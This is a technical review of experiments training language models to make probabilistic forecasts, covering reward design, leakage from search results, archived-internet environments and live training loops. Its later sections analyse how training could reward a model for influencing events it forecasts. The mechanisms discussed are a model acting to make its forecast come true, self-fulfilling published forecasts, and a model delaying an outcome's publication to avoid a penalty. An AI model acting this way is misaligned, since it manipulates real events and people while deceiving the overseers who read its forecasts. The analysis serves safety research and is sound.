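Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate a team's chance of winning while an American football game is in progress. They found that ordinary training on the final probability made the model's written reasoning incoherent. To fix this, they tried having the model give a number without any reasoning, and they also tried a gradient mask, which applies the training update to the model's answer but not to its reasoning text. With the mask, the forecasts continued to follow from the reasoning.

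If training disconnects a model's reasoning from its answer, oversight suffers as well as quality. Turtel and colleagues count readable reasoning among the strengths of their approach. An operator would naturally look there first to check whether a model was considering the effects of its own forecast, but the reasoning would be of little use for this if the answer didn't depend on it.

### Generating questions from the news

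People write too few forecasting questions to train models on a large scale, and their questions cluster around a few topics, such as US politics, so developers have automated the work. Turtel and colleagues got their 100,000 additional questions from a system owned by their company, Lightning Rod Labs, in which a language model reads a stream of news and writes questions that were hard to answer at one date but easy to check later. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied outcome-based training to a larger model, Qwen3-32B. They point out that no one has to label the questions by hand, because the answers become known with time. Mantic generated its training questions with a similar system.

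Chandak and colleagues describe such a system in the most detail. They started with about 248,000 articles from outlets including CNN, Deutsche Welle and the Hindustan Times. The steps were as follows:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote up to three questions per article, with background, resolution criteria and a short answer taken from the text. One question asked who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025.
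2. A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, checked that the article settled the answer and that the question was about the future. It rejected 60% of the questions, then chose the best remaining one from each article.
3. The second model looked for hints that gave away the answer and rewrote them. More than 40% of the chosen questions contained the answer word for word, even though the instructions had told the first model to avoid this.
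4. A text search removed any question that still contained its answer, and further filters removed numerical answers and questions that resolved before 2024.

About 52,000 of the original 745,000 questions remained. To check them, Chandak and colleagues gave another model the questions and the source articles, and it answered 95% correctly.

Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the wording. Removing the leaked answers was enough to make training useful, but 10,000 fully filtered questions gave better results than 30,000 with only the leaked answers removed. *Curating the Future*, the later conference version of the paper, gives this finding more prominence.

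News reports also create a problem with dates, because an article may describe something that happened weeks earlier. Other articles from before the supposed resolution date may then already contain the answer. Chandak and colleagues therefore gave the model only articles published at least a month before resolution. They took these from a fixed archive because search engines can return pages updated since the date shown.

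### Rewarding the right answer as well as honest confidence

The question about Ukraine's prime minister has no list of options, so the model has to name a person and state its confidence. Chandak and colleagues preferred this format because a model rarely guesses the right name by luck. With yes-or-no questions, a badly reasoned answer is often right by luck, and training then reinforces the bad reasoning.

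The simplest reward would be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, explain why this damages calibration: the model loses nothing by guessing or by being too confident. Chandak and colleagues used a reward of the kind that Damani and colleagues proposed, adapted from the Brier score. If the model gives its answer a probability q, it receives

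1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right
−q² if it is wrong

If an answer has probability c of being right, the expected reward is highest, at c², when the stated confidence q equals c. This encourages the model to state its confidence accurately but gives it very little incentive to attempt difficult questions. An answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of at most 0.01, compared with 0 for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. A model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time.

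Chandak and colleagues therefore added one extra point for a correct answer. This raises the expected reward for the same 10% guess to 0.11. The extra point does not depend on q, so the model still does best by stating its real confidence. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved with no loss in the Brier-style score.

The resulting model, OpenForecaster-8B, has 8 billion parameters. On 302 new questions from May to August 2025, it had a better Brier-style score than gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 15 times as many parameters, though some of the larger models it was compared with named the right answer more often. OpenForecaster-8B's calibration also improved on general-knowledge and science tests unrelated to forecasting. But training only on questions without answer options did not improve its forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so the final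 training set also included 2,000 of those.

The extra point would be more harmful if a developer used it for live events. Suppose a model could raise its answer's chance of being right from 50% to 90%, and states its confidence honestly both times. Its expected reward would go from 0.75 to 1.71, a gain of 0.96. With an ordinary Brier reward on a yes-or-no question, the same change is worth 0.16. The combined reward covers a range three times as wide, but the gain is still twice as large after adjusting for that. A model can also get this gain only by making its own answer come true. No model could do this on the archived questions that Chandak and colleagues used.

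### How much the research contributes

Mantic used the larger gpt-oss-120b and much more thorough research. Before training, the company ran its search agents on every question and stored their summaries as fixed prompts. According to the guest post for Thinking Machines, training raised the model's Metaculus baseline score from 38.6 to 45.8 on questions from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025, slightly ahead of the best general-purpose models in the comparison, including Gemini 3 Pro. In terms of probabilities, the geometric mean of the model's forecasts for what actually happened rose from about 65% to 69%.

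Mantic also trained a version without the research or the tools for building a forecast from several scenarios. It gained 3 points, compared with 7 for the full system, and never reached the score that the full system had before training. Research and tools together improved the score more than training alone did. They also made the training more effective, perhaps because a model can learn little about weighing evidence if its prompt contains hardly any. Mantic removed both at once, so the result does not separate their effects.

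The trained model's errors also differed from those of other models. The best combination of five forecasts that Mantic found included two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

The test results call for some caution because some of the training questions concern events after the tournament that supplied the test questions. A model trained on the outcomes of late 2025 could have picked up hints about what happened that spring. The other models in the comparison had knowledge cutoffs before the tournament and no such training. The effect may well be small, since the model learns very little from each outcome, but Turtel and colleagues avoid the problem by strictly separating training and test questions by date. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) identify leakage of this general kind as a major reason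 to distrust reported results.

### Replacing the outcome with a probability

All of these experiments score each probability against a single outcome, which is a noisy signal, so training has to average over many questions. For example, estimating a rate near 50% with a standard error of five percentage points takes 100 outcomes.

In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) tried to measure how much noisy outcomes harm training, using school mathematics problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded one copy of a small model for getting close to the correct answer. For a second copy, Levy treated the answer as a probability and replaced it with a random draw, so an answer of 60 became 100 with 60% probability and 0 otherwise. A third copy received rewards only for correct formatting. After 512 examples, the first copy got about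 75% of the problems right and the third about 67.5%. The copy trained on random draws averaged about 65% over several runs, slightly worse than the copy rewarded only for formatting.

Levy then trained models on 512 Polymarket questions, using the current market price as the target instead of the outcome. The reward was a log score weighted by the market's probabilities for Yes and No. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from −1.66 to −0.42, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at −0.62. The small model had learned to match market prices more closely than Claude did, but this doesn't show that it was better at predicting events. When Levy trained models on outcomes, with access to old versions of Wikipedia, they ended up answering 50% to every question.

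These results probably understate how well training on outcomes works. The Wikipedia experiment differed in its questions and source of information as well as its target. Levy also kept the division by the standard deviation, and added a note in October 2026 that this weakens the outcome-based results. Turtel and colleagues, Mantic, and Chandak and colleagues all left out the division, and their models learned from outcomes successfully.

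Market prices have a different weakness, which is bias. If traders consistently overestimate some kind of event by five points, the model will learn to do the same, and training on more prices won't correct it. Training on prices may still be worthwhile for now, since Polymarket's prices were much more accurate than any of Turtel and colleagues' models. But training a model to reproduce market prices doesn't reward it for being more accurate than the market.

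Singh and colleagues rewarded their model for matching how often football teams in a similar position had gone on to win, rather than for matching the actual result of each game. The trained model was as well calibrated as the betting market when it answered without written reasoning. Training on actual results had failed, and one likely reason is that every play in a game shares the same final result, so a large collection of plays contains far fewer independent outcomes. The historical average works for football because there are thousands of comparable situations, but nobody could calculate one for an event like a US attack on Venezuela. A simple statistical table had the same Brier score as the trained model, so the experiment is stronger evidence about calibration than about judgment.

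The choice of target also affects whether training can reward influencing events. Some of Levy's markets were still open and their events undecided, but Levy had recorded the target prices beforehand, so the model could not change its reward by influencing the events or the prices. A developer could use the same method to train on current questions without waiting for them to resolve. Recording the price after publishing the forecast would be riskier, because a forecast that traders trust could move the price even if it has no effect on the event.

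### Skill without the chance to influence

In the other forecasting experiments, the events behind both the training and test questions had finished before the model made its first attempt. Chandak and colleagues also chose their reward and other settings by comparing results on resolved questions, so their selection of the final version could not favor influence either. The 0.025 improvement in Turtel and colleagues' Brier score may be partly due to undetected leakage or luck, but none of it can come from changing events. A developer can therefore train a substantially better forecaster without ever rewarding it for influence.

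For the same reason, these experiments do not show what the models would do if they could influence outcomes, and adding more resolved questions would not help. The models' forecasts went only to a scoring program, so no supplier, voter or trader acted on them.

Archives also go out of date when a developer switches to a base model with a later knowledge cutoff, because the old questions resolved before that cutoff. Chandak and colleagues designed their system to keep producing new questions from the latest news. If the developer has been publishing forecasts in the meantime, the new questions may include events that those forecasts affected. The new model still could not change the answers during training, but its training data would contain the effects of its predecessor's forecasts.

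## Training experiments with search in an archived internet

A model trained on prepared research learns to weigh evidence that others have collected. In 2026 several groups also trained models to collect the evidence themselves. The model writes its own search queries, and the reward from the resolved question reinforces both the queries and the forecast. Because the model uses tools to earn its reward, it is more important to know what those tools can access.

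### Where prepared research runs out

The small models that Levy trained on Polymarket prices seemed to plateau. Three Qwen models of different sizes all ended with scores between −0.42 and −0.31 (higher is better), and the scores did not follow the order of model size. Levy concluded that the short news summaries in the prompt were now limiting performance. When a summary was wrong, the models followed it. One question asked whether the ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break by 11 July 2025, and the summary claimed that early violations had already settled the answer as Yes. The model answered 100%, while the market price was 0.6%. The scoring rule may explain part of the plateau, since even a model that reproduced every price exactly would score below zero.

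Mantic, whose prepared research had improved its forecasts more than training did, reached a similar conclusion and proposed moving the search into training.

Forecasting skill learned from supplied articles may also carry over poorly when a model has to search for itself. In the AlphaBet experiments, Ye and colleagues trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air with the OpenForecaster method, which uses a fixed set of articles, and then gave it search tools. It made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Its Brier score was 0.765, slightly worse than the untrained model's 0.731. This version of the score adds up the squared errors over all possible answers, so it runs from 0 to 2. The same training helped on a second benchmark, FutureX, so the evidence is mixed.

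### Learning to search on resolved Polymarket questions

Yusuf Afifi and colleagues included the whole process in training in *Do Your Own Research*. They collected 2,113 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket for training and 265 for testing, and gave each a cutoff date 7 to 90 days before it resolved. They kept only questions with a market price between 10% and 90% at the cutoff, to exclude those where traders had already settled on an answer. All the cutoffs fall after the base model's release, and every test question resolved after the last training question.

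The model has up to ten turns per question, in which it can:

- search the web, at most three times
- open a page, which another language model summarizes
- read Wikipedia articles as they stood on an earlier date
- retrieve financial and economic data up to the cutoff
- extrapolate a trend
- submit a probability with a written rationale, which ends the attempt

The model is prompted to give an updated probability with every tool call, so each attempt records how the forecast changed. One question was whether President Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The trained model started at 15%, citing Trump's first-term record, and its forecast gradually fell to 8%. It then found an Al Jazeera article from April about negotiations on a nuclear agreement, and its forecast rose to 75%. After reading the page, it noted that the talks ran through intermediaries, while the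 resolution criteria required Trump to be physically present. It submitted 20%, and the question resolved No.

Afifi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. They used GRPO for a single pass through the questions, with about 17,000 rollouts. The reward is one minus the Brier score, or 0.55 if the attempt ends without a forecast. Answering 50% guarantees 0.75, so the model never gains by ending without a forecast.

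They compared the trained model with four commercial models that had the same tools and limits. The scores below are "soft" Brier scores, which count a missing answer as 50%. The second column covers the test questions with a market price between 30% and 70%.

| Forecaster | All 265 questions | 104 uncertain questions |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.189 | 0.232 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
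| Trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.254 | 0.274 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 | 0.281 |

Afifi and colleagues present this as a win over every frontier model they tested, but the lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is only 0.002, far too small to rank the two. Opus answered 35% on the Iran question, and answering 20% instead would have changed its score on that question alone by 0.08. The lead over the other three models is more substantial, at 0.019 to 0.032. But all five models did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. The questions were hard by design, yet the market's score shows that useful information existed. The trained model's clearest advantage is its price, about 1 cent per question compared with 24 cents for Opus.

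Training had larger effects on calibration and tool use. Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions on which the model submitted a forecast rose from 79% to nearly 100%. Search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per rollout. The first figure exceeds the limit of three, so it presumably includes attempts that the software blocked. Afifi and colleagues found that the trained model repeated itself less after a search returned no results, and reasoned more from the evidence it had.

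The paper concludes that the model learns to forecast by learning to search, but its own run with search switched off casts doubt on this. Calibration error in that run fell from 0.170 to 0.103, a larger proportional drop than with search. Much of the improvement probably came from the model learning how confident to be.

### What the market price is worth

Afifi and colleagues hid the market price from the model during training and in the main comparison. When they made the price available, every model's forecasts moved towards it. The scores then ranged from 0.186 to 0.215, against 0.189 for the market, and no model reliably beat the price. If models could see prices, a test would therefore mostly measure how well they copy the market, and rewarding accuracy in training would mostly teach them to copy it.

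They also measured how much worse each model scored without the price. The difference was 0.055 to 0.075 for the commercial models and about 0.04 for Qwen, both before and after training. These differences are several times larger than any effect of training that they found, and large enough to change the ranking. If having the price improved the scores in the table by these amounts, the trained model would score about 0.21 and Opus 0.20 or better.

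*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets, also without showing them the prices. Seven of the ten beat the market price when it was within ten points of 50%, and all ten did much worse than the price when it was above 90% or below 10%. The results of Afifi and colleagues agree only in part, because the market still beat their trained model on uncertain questions, though by less (0.042) than on all questions (0.065).

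### Replaying the news

Live search results change from week to week, so nobody can exactly repeat a training run that uses them. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a fixed archive of 18.8 million news articles from March 2025 to May 2026, linked to 1,568 resolved Polymarket events. The software replays each event as a series of dates, usually three to ten. On each date, the model can search and read only the articles dated up to that day, run Python code, and give a probability for every possible answer. A developer can later give a different model the same events, dates and articles.

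The 230 test events opened and closed between March and May 2026, after the training events closed. Access to the archive improved the Brier score of all 12 models that Ye, Wang and their coauthors tested. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.546 on the 0-to-2 scale, while the market scored 0.498 and assigning equal probabilities to every answer scored 0.771.

Their training experiment used imitation instead of rewards. They recorded the searches, reasoning and forecasts of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,028 training events, then fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to reproduce them. The smaller model's Brier score improved from 0.924, worse than equal probabilities would score, to 0.749, slightly better. Its tool calls rose from 1.4 to 3.7 per forecast.

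AlphaBet added reinforcement learning in the same environment. Ye and colleagues scored GLM-4.5-Air's forecasts from several dates for each event, which gave them 3,965 forecasting tasks from 1,028 outcomes. The Brier score on the test events improved from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.668 when the model trained on only one date per event.

They then separated the effect of better searching from that of better judgment. They saved the articles that the original model and the trained model had each found, and gave both collections to models without tools.

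| Model making the forecast | Original model's articles | Trained model's articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original GLM-4.5-Air | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| Trained GLM-4.5-Air | 0.642 | 0.628 |

The total improvement is 0.074, from 0.702 to 0.628, and the better articles account for about a fifth of it. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also forecast slightly better from the trained model's articles, by 0.011 and 0.012, so training improved the research in general. But most of the gain came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities, as it did in Afifi and colleagues' run without search.

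### Levy's archived internet

Levy first tried training a model with a search tool that offered only old versions of Wikipedia, and the model ended up answering 50% to every question. After the thesis, Levy built a much fuller imitation of the internet. Searches go to Wikipedia's archives and AskNews, a news service. When the model opens a web page, the software fetches an old copy from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of websites, without telling the model. Financial data and Google search trends stop at the forecast date.

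Levy used this environment to train DeepSeek V3.1, a large open model, on real outcomes, and tested it on 100 randomly chosen resolved questions from Metaculus' Spring 2026 competition for AI forecasters. The trained model scored better than much larger commercial models and was still improving with further training. An average over 100 questions has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so small gaps between models could easily be due to chance. Levy also changed the tools and the training questions along the way, so the improvement has several possible causes.

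A model trained with as few as three tool calls per question could make good use of ten during testing. Training on long attempts takes a lot of compute, so training with fewer calls required much less compute.

In March 2026, Levy entered one version of the model in live Metaculus competitions, where it won a few hundred dollars. The winnings are modest evidence of skill, but the answers could not have leaked because the events had not happened yet. The model did better with simple live tools than with the archived ones. It did not match the best systems, which do more elaborate research and combine forecasts from several models.

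### How later information gets in

All these projects depend on keeping later information away from the model, and an ordinary search engine cannot do this reliably. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and searched Google for pages dated before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

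They describe four ways in which this happens:

- The site's owner updates a page. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- An old article carries new links. A 2016 page had a "related articles" box that mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question.
- The page gives the wrong date. One that claimed a last update in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
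- Something is missing. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025 listed no war, which suggested that none had happened.

To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. With only clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, about the same as without search. With pages that contained the answer or major later information, it was 0.108. This difference is larger than any improvement from training in the experiments on yes-or-no questions.

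Search rankings can leak information even if every page predates the cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a search for "October 7", limited to pages from before 2022. The top results are about conflict in the Middle East, apparently because the ranking reflects the attack of 7 October 2023. Date filtering also makes the results of Lee and colleagues harder to interpret. Their models gained most from search just before a market closed, which either fresh news or leaks could explain.

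Leaks during training inflate the model's score and also teach it bad habits. Suppose that one of four attempts at a question finds a page that reveals the answer is Yes. That attempt forecasts 99% and earns a reward of almost 1, while the other three forecast 60% and earn 0.84. GRPO then makes the model more likely to repeat the first attempt's search queries and its near-certainty. Over many questions, the model learns to search for the answer and to trust anything that looks like one. If an event hasn't happened yet, there is no answer to find, and these habits would lead to wasted searches and overconfident forecasts.

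Afifi and colleagues searched the live web, so they put three filters between the results and the model. The first blocks prediction-market sites and their copies. The second checks dates, discarding later pages and deleting lines that contain later facts. In the third, Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, reads each remaining result and decides whether to keep it. Of the five models they tried in this role, only Haiku made no mistakes on labeled examples. The other four tended to discard legitimate evidence.

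Strict filters leave the model with little to read. In the Iran example, several searches returned one result or none. Blocking a page can also leak information. When Opus tried to open a Wikipedia article related to the question, it got an error message saying that the page contained the date 18 June 2026, which was after the cutoff. The message suggested that something worth recording had happened a week after the forecast date, though it did not reveal the answer.

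A fixed archive avoids search rankings shaped by later events, but its dates can still be wrong. In Forecast-Dojo, 59% of the articles carry a publication date, 28% a modification date and 13% only the date on which the archive collected them. If a newspaper revised an article without changing its date, the archive would show the new text too early. Ye, Wang and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.6 read the most relevant articles for each event and flag any that revealed the outcome. This check and a requirement that the archive contain enough evidence removed 148 of the 378 remaining candidates for the test set.

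Filtering search results cannot remove answers that a model learned from its training text. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives a method for estimating how much a test on past questions understates a model's true error when its training text extends beyond the forecast date. A developer could use this estimate to correct a reported score, but the correction would not fix a model that had already learned from inflated rewards.

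Another approach is to penalize the model for using leaked information. In *TEMPO* (2026), the model lists each piece of evidence with the date of its source, and the GRPO reward includes a penalty for claims from after the cutoff. This works only to the extent that the program can detect false dates.

In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) removed the outcome from the reward. A second language model grades each stage of the research on its searches, evidence, reasoning, probabilities and notes, without knowing how the question resolved. The grade runs from 0 to 1, but a stage that uses leaked information or invents facts receives −1. On 126 Polymarket questions, one model trained this way improved from 0.162 to 0.147, while another, trained with GRPO, reached only 0.160.

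A reward that ignores the outcome gives a model no credit for finding a leaked answer or influencing an event. But it rewards whatever the grader scores highly, which may not be accuracy. Chai and colleagues found that attempts with errors in their research or reasoning reached the right outcome about as often as attempts without them. They take this as evidence that outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of reasoning. The result could also mean that the errors they penalize have little effect on accuracy.

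### Tools that read only the past

Models in the outcome-based experiments could not influence the events they forecast, because every event was over before the rollout began, as in training on prepared research. This was true even of Afifi and colleagues' model, which searched the live web. The archive or filter serves a separate purpose, keeping the answers out of the search results. Training with search may still seem closer to teaching influence than training on prepared research does, because the model learns to take actions that lead to higher rewards.

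Ye and colleagues state this condition explicitly in their proof that AlphaBet's training rewards honest forecasts. They assume that the model's behavior affects neither the outcome nor the available evidence. The assumption about the outcome always holds for resolved events. They also assume that nothing leaks, which a developer has to work to ensure.

The tools also limit what the model can learn. Training reinforces searching, reading and calculating because the environments offer little else. No tool sends messages, places trades or edits pages, so training neither encourages nor discourages these actions. In a leaky environment, the model would also learn that it can use tools to score highly without forecasting better. Nobody has tested whether a model that learned this would be more willing to interfere with events.

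Once an operator gives the same model live tools and questions about undecided events, its actions could affect those events. If the tools only search and read, its published forecast remains the main way to influence an event. A browser that can submit forms, code with internet access or a trading account would let it act directly. Levy argues for a forecaster that can only read until it gives its answer. The model gets no reward for influencing an event unless the operator also trains it on the results, but it may still tend to act because of its earlier training on other tasks.

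Search habits learned in an archive may also fit the live web badly. Afifi and colleagues' model learned to search less in an environment where many searches came back empty, so it might stop too early where searches work well. Levy's live entry suggests that the problem is manageable, since that model improved when given better tools.

If a developer read thousands of archived rollouts and found no attempts to influence an event, that would be weak evidence of safety, because the model had no means of influencing one. The model may also have known that the events were over. Afifi and colleagues' software returned error messages that mentioned a "leak filter", and the model wrote about its cutoff date while it worked. Levy hid the date limits and saw no sign that the model noticed them. Those rollouts are somewhat better evidence of how the model would search on a live question, but they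 still don't show what it would do with a tool that lets it change something.

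## Live training on events that have not yet happened

In live training, the model forecasts open questions, and the developer updates the model once the outcomes are known. This prevents leaked answers, because a search engine cannot return the result of an event that has not happened. It also removes a protection of archived training, which uses finished events that the model cannot influence. The best-documented example is *FutureWorld*, which researchers at the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing and several Chinese universities released in April 2026.

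### One day of the loop

*FutureWorld* runs on a daily cycle:

1. Software collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions using fixed templates. One question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F. A language model rejects questions that are trivial, unsafe or impossible to settle objectively.
2. From about 2,000 questions, the software picks 500, balancing the subject areas and avoiding near-duplicates.
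3. At 20:00, the model starts on the questions, with four attempts at each. It has to search the live web at least once before it gives a probability. The software stores the queries, the search results and the forecast.
4. At 20:30 the next day, a separate script for each source website looks up the answers. If a script finds no answer, the software discards the question.
5. The software fills in the missing rewards, using the negative of the Brier score, or −1 if the attempt contains no valid probability. GRPO then updates the model's weights.

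Most reinforcement learning software requires a reward as soon as an attempt ends, so the researchers modified an existing framework to store unscored attempts and replay them later. The model starts each evening's forecasts half an hour before it learns from the previous evening's, so each update uses attempts by a slightly older version of the model.

The lag is a single update with one-day questions. If questions took about six weeks to resolve, the average in Halawi and colleagues' collection, the model would train on attempts by a version about 40 updates old. GRPO works best on text that the current model could plausibly have written, which is a practical reason to use short questions in live loops.

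### Eight days with three small models

The researchers trained three open models with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters for eight days. They saved a copy of each model after every day, then had all the copies and the originals forecast the same 500 questions on a single day. Over the eight days of training, accuracy (the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%) generally rose, the Brier score improved, and the calibration error gradually fell. The paper plots these results as curves without giving the values, so the direction of the changes is clearer than their size.

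The trained models also improved on a separate benchmark that includes multiple-choice and numerical questions, and sometimes beat GPT-5.4 with web search. Those wins are weak evidence because the benchmark has at most 50 questions a day and scores vary a lot. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 47 out of 100 on 3 May and 22 two days later.

The experiment was small. Eight days at 500 questions a day gives 4,000 questions, of which about 2,600 remain at the observed discard rate. Some of the improvement may come from learning to state a valid probability, since an answer without one earns the lowest possible reward. The researchers did not train the same models on archived questions, so the results do not show that live training works better.

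For comparison, when Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on past events, its Brier score improved by 27% and its calibration error halved.

### What the model could have influenced

The *FutureWorld* model's only tool is a simple interface to Google search, so it cannot send messages, post comments or place trades. Its searches could still affect the answer to a question about search activity. Suppose the question is whether a term will get more than 10,000 Google searches tomorrow. If each of the four attempts searches for the term three times, they add 12 searches, which matters only if the count would otherwise fall just short. If the threshold were 100, those 12 searches could easily decide the answer, unless Google excludes automated queries from its count.

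More thorough research would have a larger effect. Chai and colleagues, who also train on open questions, allow up to 200 tool calls per attempt, or 800 over four attempts. Their model can also open web pages, so a question about a page's view count would raise the same problem.

The one-day horizon leaves little time for influence. Nobody can change the weather in Dallas overnight, and most prices and football results are nearly as hard to influence. Other questions depend on what a few people decide. For one question in the *FutureWorld* benchmark, the model must predict which of 22 listed words and phrases Google will use on its next earnings call. An executive who saw the forecast could make it come true with one sentence. A short horizon also has a drawback, because if an action did work, the model would receive the reward the next evening.

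A published forecast can influence an event only if someone sees it before the outcome is decided. The software stores the forecasts until the outcomes are known, and the paper mentions no step that publishes them. If the researchers kept them private, the forecasts could not have influenced events this way during training. But the paper does not say that forecasts must be kept private, and an operator who copied the design could publish them on a website without changing the training code.

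The researchers let the model visit prediction-market sites, as other developers of search agents usually do. Chai and colleagues describe a forecast on whether a character would say "leprechaun" in an episode of the television series *President Curtis*. Their agent started at 4%. It then learned that a central character is half leprechaun, found a high price for Yes on Polymarket, and raised its forecast to 95%, citing the price, and the answer was Yes. Reading a price does not change the event, but if all four attempts at a question copy the same price, they get identical rewards and the model learns nothing from that question.

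### The questions without answers

Over five days, *FutureWorld* could not retrieve answers to 35.65% of its questions on schedule. Some websites published late, and some events were postponed or canceled. The researchers acknowledge that discarding these questions wastes computation. Discarding them could also bias the model.

Suppose one kind of event happens 40% of the time. When it happens, the website always reports it by the evening, but when it doesn't, the website confirms this by then only half the time. Of every 100 questions, 40 resolve Yes, 30 resolve No and the software discards the other 30. The event happened in 57% of the remaining questions, so the model learns to forecast 57% instead of 40%. A test that discards questions in the same way would still show good calibration. The paper does not compare the discarded questions with the others, so the actual bias could be large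 or close to zero.

Discarding questions whose answers appear after 20:30 creates another way to benefit from influence. A confident forecast that turns out wrong receives a large penalty, but a discarded question receives none. By delaying the publication of an answer that would prove it wrong, a model could therefore protect its score without changing the event. A model limited to search queries has no realistic way to do this, but one that could email the website's staff might.

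### Which attempt gets the credit

Even if the model could influence an event, training would encourage it to do so only if the attempt that influenced the event earned a higher reward than the others. In *FutureWorld*, all four attempts at a question are scored against the same outcome. Suppose the first attempt forecasts 95% and the other three forecast 30%. The table shows each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average.

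| Attempt | Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | +0.37 | −0.61 |
| Each of the other three | 30% | −0.12 | +0.20 |

If the event has a 30% chance of happening, the first attempt's average advantage is −0.32, and training makes that attempt less likely. If the attempt also includes an action that raises the chance to 90%, its average advantage becomes +0.27, and training makes the whole attempt more likely, including the action. This happens because the advantage is calculated the same way whether the attempt predicted the event or caused it.

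These figures leave out a step in standard GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. With this step, the first attempt's advantage is +1.73 if the event happens and −1.73 if it does not, so training reinforces the 95% forecast whenever the event is more likely than not. Without it, the event's probability has to exceed 62.5%. *FutureWorld* names GRPO as its method and does not mention removing the division.

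The shared outcome usually weakens the credit for influence. Suppose all four attempts forecast 60%, and an action in the first raises the event's chance from 60% to 90%. All four forecasts get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the action gets no credit. If each attempt had its own outcome, the first would have an average advantage of about +0.05. Credit can also go to an attempt that took no action. If the first attempt had acted and forecast 95%, a second attempt that forecast 95% without acting would have received the same reward.

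An action can still earn credit if the attempt that takes it also makes a different forecast from the others. In the table's example, sharing the outcome increases that credit, because causing the event makes the other three forecasts wrong. The first attempt's average advantage is +0.27, but it would be only +0.09 if each attempt had its own outcome. To earn this credit, the model would have to act and raise its forecast in the same attempt, as one would expect if it could predict the action's effect.

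Small effects would also be hard to detect. An action that raises the event's probability by one percentage point adds about 0.01 to the first attempt's average advantage, while random variation moves that advantage by about 0.45. The model would need roughly 2,000 attempts with the action to reduce the noise in the average to the size of the effect, and eight days of *FutureWorld* produced only about 10,000 usable attempts in total. An action that raised the probability from 30% to 90% would be detectable after a few attempts, but the model would first have to be able to carry it out and try doing so.

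Published forecasts work differently because people react to them. For example, the struggling retailer's chance of bankruptcy is 20% plus 0.4 times the published forecast. Suppose the model forecasts 30% in three attempts and 34% in a fourth, and the developer publishes the average, 31%. The chance of bankruptcy is then 32.4%. The 34% forecast is closer to this, so it gets a higher reward on average, and training moves the model's forecasts up towards the self-fulfilling forecast of 33%.

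A forecast of 0% had the best expected score because it makes the outcome most predictable. But a more predictable outcome raises all four rewards equally, so the gain disappears when the program subtracts the group's average. Comparing attempts that share an outcome therefore removes most of the incentive to publish exaggerated forecasts.

This protection depends on the training method. PPO, another common form of reinforcement learning, usually compares each reward with a learned estimate of the reward expected on that question. It would then credit an attempt for any reward gained by making the event more predictable.

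In principle, a model in the *FutureWorld* loop could earn reward by influencing events, since the outcomes come after the forecasts and determine the rewards. The paper reports no test for this, though it discusses other risks, including speculative trading, political targeting and overreliance on uncertain predictions. Influence probably contributed nothing to the improvement, because the model had only a search tool, the questions had a one-day horizon, and there is no sign that the forecasts were published.

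### Grading the reasoning instead of the forecast

Developers can also train on open questions without waiting for the answers. In April 2026, the Chinese company UniPat AI (2026) launched EchoZ-1.0, a forecasting model from its Echo system. The model forecasts events that have not happened yet, and its reward comes from a rubric that scores its reasoning.

Outcomes still affect the choice of rubric. According to Machine Heart's *Echo*, language models propose grading criteria for each subject area, and the software refines each set separately until the models with the highest grades also forecast best on real questions. The rubric for politics has 20 criteria, one of which rewards recognizing when the absence of news is informative. UniPat's public leaderboard ranks only 12 models. If the company uses that ranking to choose its criteria, many different sets of 20 would probably fit the ranking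 equally well.

This arrangement does little to reward a model for influencing events. Interfering with an event would not improve the grade for that attempt. It could improve the model's place in the ranking, but only if the software adopted a criterion that happened to favor the reasoning that accompanied the interference.

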